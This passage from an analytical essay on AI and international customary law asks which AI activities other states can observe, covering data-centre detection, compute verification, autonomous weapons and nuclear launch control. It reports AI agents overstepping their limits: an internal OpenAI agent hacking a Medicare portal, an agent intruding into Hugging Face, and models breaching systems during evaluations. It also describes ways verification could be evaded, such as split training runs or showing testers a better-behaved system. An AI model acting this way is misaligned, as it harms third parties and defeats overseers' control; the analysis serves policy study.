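Excluding the unclear entries, the visibility view is right in two of six cases, the conduct view in five of six and the interest view in four of five. These scores are weak evidence, because random guessing with even odds would get at least five of six cases right about 11 per cent of the time. With three independent sets of guesses, the chance that at least one would do this well is 29 per cent.

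Even that calculation treats the cases as independent, which they aren't. The United States and Russia appear in nearly all of them, and one change in American policy could alter several rows. The conduct view also has an advantage over its rivals because customary bans are rare, so its prediction of no ban on tests or stockpiles will usually be right, whatever the reason. Anyone who draws up such a table also already knows how the cases turned out. This particularly helps the interest view, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a state had little to lose.

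The comparison within nuclear testing is probably better evidence than the totals, because the states and their promises stay the same and the main difference is what others can detect. It suggests that visibility affects whether states obey a rule more than whether the rule becomes law.

A large nuclear test by one of the five recognised powers would be more informative. Everyone would know about it within hours. If governments said it broke a law binding on all states, including India and Pakistan, this would be the best example for the visibility view of custom prohibiting a visible act short of use. If they called it only reckless or a breach of a moratorium, thirty years of watching one another would have produced a strong habit but little law.

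## Which AI activities can other states see?

The observability explanation applies to AI only if other states can see harmful deployment more easily than development, much as they can see a gas attack more easily than a stockpile of gas.

Other states can easily see a chatbot on the open web. But outsiders may not find out when a company runs a system on its own servers or an army installs one in a drone. Training the most powerful systems takes buildings large enough to find in satellite pictures.

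### Large training runs

Companies train the largest AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI finds the data centres that house these chips by searching satellite pictures for cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. It estimates a site's power from the number and size of the fans and compares the result with building and air-quality permits. Private firms do similar work. One of them, SemiAnalysis, sells its estimates to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

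In November 2026 Epoch AI covered 96 data center sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The largest by power, at about 1,037 megawatts, was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the AI company Anthropic. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives San Diego's average use as about 800 megawatts.

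Public information has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites in the database are American. Governments with their own spy satellites presumably know more.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what outsiders can learn about a foreign site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, noticed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around some fans, which meant the fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four main buildings were running. Their best estimate of the site's computing power was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the range was 36,000 to 141,000.

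None of this reveals what the chips are being used for. The same chips can be used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and they heat the building in every case. A developer can also replace a model's training data with far more dangerous data without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Diplomats in 1925 similarly could not tell from chlorine exports how the chlorine would be used.

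An outsider may know who owns a data centre and still not know who is training a model there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a huge site in Memphis where SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. Epoch AI adds that such rental arrangements are often secret.

A halt in training is even harder for other states to see. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of one kind of training and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Satellites could not confirm this, because OpenAI could have been using the chips for other work. Outsiders had to take the company's word for it, as they do when a government says it has no nerve gas.

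Size also becomes less useful for detection over time, because training an AI to a given level of ability takes less power each year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that better training methods cut the computation needed about threefold a year, while chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Together, these cut the power needed by a factor of about 4.8 a year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 100 megawatts to train today would take about 21 megawatts next year and 4 the year after.

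A site with 5,000 H100 chips is easy to hide. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, it needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. A state could also split a run of 100,000 chips among twenty such sites. This might cost 30 per cent more, which Scher and Thiergart think a determined government would pay. The newest systems will probably still need the biggest sites, so satellite images are a decent way to identify states at the frontier, but they are unreliable for finding states that have only reached last year's level.

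### What inspectors could check

For this reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones as they leave the factory and follow them to their data centres. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to find.

Inspectors have to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. One of the more practical ideas is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between groups. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers a written question only has to send out some text. The groups could therefore still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. However, slow connections would also hamper work with images and video, and developers might find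 training methods that need less communication.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, three technical and three that rely on people. The table combines these layers with the main proposals from Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What it could establish | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, physical counts and cameras | Declared chips are where they should be | Within about a year, if states allow access |
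| Location signals from chips | The same, without visits | 2 to 4 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups are not training one large model | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating part of the declared work | The chips did what their operator declared | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Needs more research, perhaps new chips |
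| Taps on the data passing between chips | Data traffic matches the declared work | Needs more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs more research |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything an insider knows and reveals | Now, but with uncertain results |

Baker and colleagues think that each of their six layers could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and that several together would be stronger. If each layer had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it 95 per cent of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 78 per cent of the time. The 78 per cent figure is probably too high, because a government that keeps its staff loyal or frightened weakens all three at once.

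Both studies treat large-scale deployment much like large-scale training. Either one occupies thousands of chips for months, and inspectors can ask the operator to account for them. This kind of check depends more on scale than on whether the chips are training a system or running one.

The checks fail for small deployments. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5 per cent is equal to 5,000 chips, enough for one part of a split training run. A hacking operation on 64 chips would use 0.064 per cent of the site's capacity, too little to distinguish from measurement error. Baker and colleagues concede that most of their verification layers would miss deployments this small, partly because so few people need to know about them.

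Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by another route. To monitor how people use a model, inspectors have to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, inside a few closely guarded data centres, but this fails once someone has taken a copy. The League of Nations committee concluded nearly the reverse about gas in 1932, when it thought factories were impossible to inspect but attacks were possible to prove.

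### Use inside a company or government

An AI developer can use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, months before the public hears of it. From outside, this looks like any other use of the data centre. Employees know about it, the company that rents out the chips may suspect it, and spies can try to find out. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who only tested public products would miss hidden disinformation and hacking operations, as well as unsafe research.

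Internal use may become visible when it goes wrong, but a breach in Australia suggests that this doesn't happen reliably. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

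The government agency in charge of the portal did not notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after its security team went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The government revealed it to the public around 24 September, about 97 days after it happened (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and described the breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack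 of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

So a government objected publicly within days of learning the facts, much as the observability explanation would predict, but it learned them from the company responsible. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and a breach that harms no patients gives nobody a reason to investigate. By contrast, the mustard gas burns on Iranian soldiers were evidence even without an admission from Iraq.

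The breach also makes it harder to separate development from deployment. OpenAI found it in a review of evaluation and training runs, so the harmful act that became visible may well have happened during development, while the company was still building or testing the system.

Outsiders learned of another incident much faster because the victim noticed it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an AI agent in its systems and said so publicly. OpenAI acknowledged the following week that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the intrusion mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. As an AI company, Hugging Face was probably better placed than most victims to recognise an AI agent.

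Axios reported that Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A developer may therefore not know what its systems have done until something prompts it to check. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for reporting such problems internally.

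These delays come from companies that eventually disclosed what had happened. Nobody can calculate the average delay for companies that didn't, and a military laboratory would have even less reason to notify its victim.

### Products that anyone can try

Public deployment fits the original assumption best. A foreign government can open an account and test a chatbot the day it comes out, and can see who developed it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users soon posted examples, and the company began withdrawing the update within days.

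Even so, testing a product has limits. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and show them a better-behaved system. Testers also can't see how a model was trained, so they may not be able to tell whether someone deliberately removed its safeguards or the safeguards failed. Much of the harm from chatbots happens in private conversations that no government reads.

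Identifying who used an AI model gets harder when its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on other machines. Investigators who recognise the model know who built it, but not necessarily who used it.

### Who chose the target?

Military use of AI can be highly visible without revealing what a rule on AI would regulate. A bystander who watches a small drone dive into a truck cannot tell whether a soldier or software picked the truck. A missing radio signal is weak evidence that software did, because on many drones the operator marks the target and software steers the last stretch in case jamming cuts the radio link.

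If investigators find a camera and a powerful processor in a drone's wreckage, the drone could probably recognise targets. But only the attacker's own records, if any exist, would show whether the crew had switched that function on.

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts monitoring the country's arms embargo reported that, a year earlier, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

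Some news reports took this to mean that a machine had killed people autonomously for the first time, but the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or that those drones were in autonomous mode at the time. "Remotely engaged" could easily describe an attack by a human operator. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The public evidence still doesn't settle what happened.

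The panel's findings about the hardware were better supported. It identified the weapon's model and held Turkey responsible for sending it to Libya in breach of the embargo. In this case, outsiders could establish who had supplied the weapon more easily than how its users had operated it, which does not fit the expectation that use is easier to observe.

Later cases have the same gap in the evidence. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could find and select targets by itself. The agency had identified a small Nvidia computer among the drone's components. These details are good evidence of what the drone can do, but not of what happened in any particular strike.

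Software can also choose targets long before a weapon takes off. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders could not have resolved the dispute by examining the bomb damage, which looks the same whether a person or a program drew up the list. When a person approves the software's suggestion in 20 seconds, even someone in the room might be unsure which of them chose the target.

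### Cyberattacks with AI

As with a gas attack, investigators of a cyberattack have to detect it, identify the weapon (in this case AI), and identify the attacker. A server's logs record the commands it received, but not whether a person or a program wrote them. Commands sent very quickly may suggest AI, but hackers were using fast automated scripts long before they had AI.

The company that supplies the AI can often see most clearly how it is used. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic published these findings on 13 November, and China rejected the accusation.

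| Incident | Who noticed the intrusion? | Who noticed the AI? | Who named the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, within 54 days | OpenAI | OpenAI, after 83 days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, the week after the public disclosure |
| Attacks using Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, after about two months; China disagreed |

In all three incidents, a company identified who was behind the activity, and in two of them the company identified itself. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no supplier monitors its use, so the victim may see only an unusually fast and persistent hacker. A government that wanted to hide its use of AI would presumably use this method.

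### From most to least visible

Harmful deployment is therefore more visible than development when the public can use the system, but often less visible when a company or government keeps the system to itself. The ranking below is a judgement about how likely other states are to learn the facts a rule on AI would depend on, assuming that whoever carries out the activity does not disclose it.

| Activity | What outsiders can observe | Who can observe it | Can they name the author? |
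|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public deployment | How the system behaves | Anyone with access | The developer, yes; whoever misuses it, often not |
| 2. Very large training run | Buildings, power and rough computing capacity, but not the model | States, satellite analysts, suppliers | The site's owner, usually; the developer, sometimes |
| 3. Military strike using AI | The strike, but rarely what chose the target | Victims, journalists, other states | The attacker, often; the role of AI, rarely |
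| 4. Cyberattack using AI | Sometimes the intrusion, less often the AI | The victim and the AI's supplier | Sometimes, after weeks or months |
| 5. Small or widely split training run | Very little | Staff, spies, perhaps chip suppliers | Only with inside information |
| 6. Deployment inside a company or government | Almost nothing unless it affects an outsider | Staff, spies, perhaps the owner of the chips | Usually, once somebody discovers it |

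## What each explanation predicts for bans on AI

For chemical weapons, the visibility view and the conduct view mostly predict the same law, because use is usually visible and possession is usually hidden. For AI, their predictions partly differ. Satellites can find the buildings where companies train the largest models, but witnesses to a drone strike can rarely tell whether software chose the target. The visibility view therefore predicts that a limit on the size of training runs is at least as likely to become customary law as a ban on letting machines pick targets, while the conduct view predicts that such a limit has almost no chance.

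If the observability explanation is right, customary bans would form first around harmful acts whose victims are visible and whose perpetrator is known. The closest equivalent to a gas attack would be an AI-run attack that shut down another country's hospitals and was traced to a government. Limits on training would bind only the states that joined a treaty, unless inspections showed who complied. With such inspections, other governments might start calling an oversized training run illegal even if the state responsible had never joined the treaty.

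On the conduct view, it matters whether a state has done something to someone. The laws of war already cover attacks by autonomous weapons, as they cover any attack, and custom could well add a more specific rule. Training a model does not by itself harm another state, so a limit on training would bind only the states that agreed to it, even if every government could observe the training.

The interest view predicts that the states that lead in AI, chiefly the United States and China, would decide which bans become customary law. They would block any rule that took away an advantage and accept one that had little effect on them. They might also favor a limit that they had already passed and their rivals had not, much as a halt to nuclear tests suited the country with the most test data.

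| Possible customary rule | Visibility view | Conduct view | Interest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear launch without a human decision | Unlikely, since outsiders can't see who or what decides | Possible | Likely, since it costs the nuclear powers little |
| No human targets chosen by machines | Slow, since the machine's role is hard to prove | Possible | Unlikely while major powers want the weapons |
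| No AI-run attacks on another state's hospitals | Likely as attribution improves | Likely, and largely law already | Likely, since the powers gain little from them |
| No public release of dangerous models | Possible, since anyone can test them | Unlikely without a treaty | Depends on who sells them |
| No training above a set size | Possible if inspectors can check it | Treaty only | Only if it suits the leaders |

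All three views can explain why no customary ban on developing AI exists today. The rules on nuclear launch and on training are more useful for telling the views apart. States would give up little by accepting a rule against nuclear launch by machine, but compliance would be nearly impossible to check. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check, but it would require states to give up much more.

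### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. An expert group worked on the subject from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the group's draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

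The treaty's 128 parties then held a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried and failed to start negotiations on a binding protocol. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

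The opponents' reasons fit the interest view fairly well. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, and cited an earlier paper of its own that asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons. As Jurist describes their positions, neither country objected that compliance would be hard to check. They may have thought so, but if the visibility view is right, it is odd that they didn't mention it, especially as it would have been a convenient excuse.

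A customary ban on everything the definition covers would also contradict decades of open practice. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can automatically track and shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments, if any, consider them illegal. A ban limited to weapons that target people would not contradict this practice.

No government appears to have protested that a strike was illegal because a machine chose the target. In the Libyan case, UN experts held Turkey responsible for breaking an arms embargo, but sending ordinary armed drones would have broken it too.

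### Who decides on a nuclear launch

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. These are political pledges, and the governments did not say that international law required human control.

American and Chinese experts want to build on the principle in other areas of military AI, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). They worry, among other things, that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to decide. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, also discusses what both states could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

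A rule requiring human control over nuclear launch would be among the hardest AI rules for outsiders to check. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear strike if its leaders were dead. Duty officers in a bunker reportedly kept the final decision, but the public in other countries learned of the system only after the Cold War. If governments came to treat human control over launch as a legal duty, that would be hard to explain on the visibility view. The interest view could explain it, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval.

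### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, has been in force for most purposes since February 2025. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and the building of face-recognition databases from indiscriminately collected pictures. Nobody may sell such systems in the EU, put them into service or use them. The Act exempts military and national security uses. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

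This looks like the division between use and possession again, but poor visibility can't be the main reason for it, because European authorities can demand documents from a company and inspect its premises. The Act's preamble instead justifies the research exemption as a way to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Legislators could have had laboratories inspected, but they chose to regulate what comes out of them. This slightly supports the conduct view, though the EU has its own courts and is therefore a poor model for law among rival states.

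Legislation is state practice, and other countries may copy the EU AI Act. But a parliament that bans social scoring probably does so because it dislikes social scoring. Unless it also thinks that international law requires the ban, its legislation is practice without opinio juris. A company that breaks Article 5 of the Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but other governments have no particular reason to protest.

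### Limits on building AI

Proposals to limit development are much further from being law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Prominent scientists and politicians signed as individuals and could not commit their governments.

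On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a narrower proposal, that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become and have safeguards ready before each step up, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that the limits should preserve humanity's control over its own future, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." A supporter of the interest view would notice that the proposal comes from a frontier company, which can help decide where the limits are set.

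Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It would be an awkward basis for customary law because companies measure it on their own computers, where satellites can't confirm the result. A cap on computing power would be cruder, but outsiders could estimate who was complying. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures. If all the leading developers published theirs and someone could check them, other states could observe restraint in development.

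| Rule or proposal | Act it restricts | Status in December 2026 | Protest after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war, applied to AI | Attacks | Law for all states | Common, but about the harm, not the AI |
| New rules on autonomous weapons | Use, perhaps development | Talks until 2028 | No specific rule to breach yet |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Use | Pledge by some nuclear powers | No known breach |
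| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Sale, putting into service, use | Law in the EU | Fines, not diplomatic protests |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Development | Campaigners' proposal | Nothing to breach |
| OpenAI leaders' limits | Development | Company's proposal | Nothing to breach |

### When the offender is a company

Australia's complaint about the Medicare breach is one of the clearest protests a government has made so far about what an AI agent did in its country. But the agent belonged to OpenAI, not to the United States, and under conclusion 4 of the International Law Commission's text on customary law, the conduct of companies is not state practice.

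OpenAI therefore can't weaken a customary rule just by breaking it, or strengthen one just by following it. Even if all the leading companies stopped at the same limit, there would be no state practice until governments acted, for example by requiring the limit by law, describing it as an international duty, or protesting when somebody crossed it. Albanese's speech at the UN counts as state practice because a prime minister speaks for a state, and a reply from the US government would count too. However, "unacceptable" is not a legal term, so a government can use it without claiming that anyone broke international law.

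A company's act can count as a state's act if the company is following the state's instructions or working under its direction or control. A state can also break the law by failing to act. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for giving no warning. The judges reasoned that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

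The word "knowingly" makes responsibility depend on what a government can observe. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only afterwards, so American officials are unlikely to have known in time to stop it. A government that wants to avoid responsibility also has a reason not to look. If companies had to report such incidents quickly to their own governments, those governments could not claim ignorance, and the injured state could complain about one that knew and did nothing.

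States' interests also affect their protests about companies. A government whose hospitals and ministries depend on a foreign company's models may prefer to complain in private. The company's home state may not want a precedent that makes it responsible for its whole AI industry.

### What has made arms control work

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied attempts to limit weapons from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. Their subject is wider than customary law, because they count any restraint as a success, written or not. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether armies can keep to it, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to take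 part.

Visibility is only one of several conditions. Scharre and Lamberth think military value most influences whether states want a limit. They also think fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international condemnation, restrains armies in the midst of war. Both judgements support the interest view.

The need for clarity helps explain the difficulties in Geneva. Any officer can understand "no gas", but a rule about "context appropriate" control leaves open how much control each context requires, so two armies could disagree about it in good faith. Armies might also find the rule hard to keep. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to limit submarine attacks and bombing from the air, but the limits broke down when crews found them impractical in war. Requiring a human to approve a drone's target creates a similar problem, because an enemy can make the drone useless by jamming its radio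 link.

A limit on training AI might need only the United States, China and a few chip-making countries at first, while the Geneva talks needed all 128 parties. A cap on computing power would also be fairly clear. But advanced AI has so many military and civilian uses that the leading states would give up a great deal by accepting a low cap.

Scharre and Lamberth listed verification among the challenges for AI arms control, but Baker and colleagues have since described several ways to check large-scale training, so verifying such training looks more feasible than it did in 2022. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on other AI or nuclear questions. The rule on nuclear launch meets Scharre and Lamberth's conditions except verification.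 It is simple, few states have to accept it, and a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself has little appeal. If the pledges last without it, verification may matter less than the other conditions.

The failure to agree on a treaty mandate in November also fits their account, because the weapons are valuable, the proposed limit is vague and many states have a veto. But with this many conditions, it is easy to find one that explains any result afterwards.

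### Would custom come too late?

If customary law grows out of visible harm, people have to suffer the harm before the rule exists. Gas injured hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and governments could still meet in Geneva in 1925 to ban its use. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone start a devastating pandemic, and that nobody could undo the damage.

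Suppose states need n visible incidents before they accept a ban, and each incident has a chance q of being irreversible. The ban then comes in time with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If states need five incidents, this is 95 per cent when q is 1 per cent, but only 59 per cent when q is 10 per cent. q probably rises as AI becomes more capable. If it doubles with each incident, from 1 per cent at the first to 16 per cent at the fifth, the probability is 72 per cent. If states acted after three incidents, it would be 93 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much waiting for one more incident can reduce the chance that a ban comes in time.

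Delay also gives armies time to get used to a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth cite the lawyer Sean Watts, who found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate. As autonomous weapons spread, there will probably be more incidents to protest about and more armies unwilling to give the weapons up. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) already describes them as "spreading fast". According to ABC News, however, activists said in November that drones had independently struck targets in a few conflicts but were not yet in widespread use.

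These points don't disprove the observability explanation. Custom may well grow out of visible harm, and if it does, it would be a poor safeguard against irreversible harm.

States can avoid the delay by making treaties, as they did with blinding lasers before any army was known to have used them. A treaty can also provide inspectors. But states can refuse to join a treaty, let it expire or leave it through an exit clause, which customary law lacks. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House doubts that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era would work now that there are three nuclear "peers". Al-Monitor mentions European countries that recently left the landmine ban because of Russian threats.

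Domestic law is quicker, because a government doesn't have to persuade its rivals and can send officials into a laboratory. Such law could reduce q by catching accidents while they are small. The EU's exemptions for research and military uses are a serious gap, though, since an irreversible accident could start in either. Each government may also hesitate to restrain its own companies while foreign ones continue.

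A third possibility is that a government announces it will not allow AI training above a certain level, states that it considers this a legal duty, and publishes enough for others to check. Its abstention would then be deliberate and known to other states, as custom requires. If enough states did this, including the leaders in AI, n could fall to zero. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in 1969 came fairly close to such a declaration, but he presented it as policy, not law. Declarations are also easy to break in secret, so they would work best for the very large training runs that outsiders can already partly see.

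### What to look for by 2036

The most useful observations would be cases in which visibility changes and interests stay the same, or the reverse.

| Observation | View it would favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A verified treaty limits training, and governments call a non-member's oversized run illegal | Visibility | A limit on development would have spread beyond the states that agreed to it |
| Inspectors can check training well, but governments accept that non-members may train what they like | Conduct | Better visibility would not have removed the need for consent |
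| Nuclear powers call human control of launch a legal duty, although nobody can check it | Interest, and to some extent conduct | The rule would be cheap and invisible |
| Opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons accept them once reliable records show who chose a target | Visibility | Evidence would have changed while the weapons' value had not |
| The same states accept the rules only after the weapons lose their military value | Interest | Value would have changed while the evidence had not |

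Some of these would be much more informative if they happened than if they didn't. Suppose the visibility view gives a 20 per cent chance that governments will call a non-member's training run illegal by 2036, the conduct view gives 2 per cent, and both views seem equally likely now. If governments do so, the probability of the visibility view rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If they don't, it falls only to 45 per cent. Ten more years without a customary limit on training would therefore be weak evidence against the visibility view.

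The talks in Geneva should provide some evidence sooner. The expert group is due to recommend by the end of 2028 whether its text should bind the states that accept it. If Russia and the United States then ask for reliable ways to record who or what chose a target, and agree to binding rules once they have them, that will lend some support to the visibility view. If they agree only after negotiators have exempted the weapons their own armies are buying, the interest view will seem more plausible.
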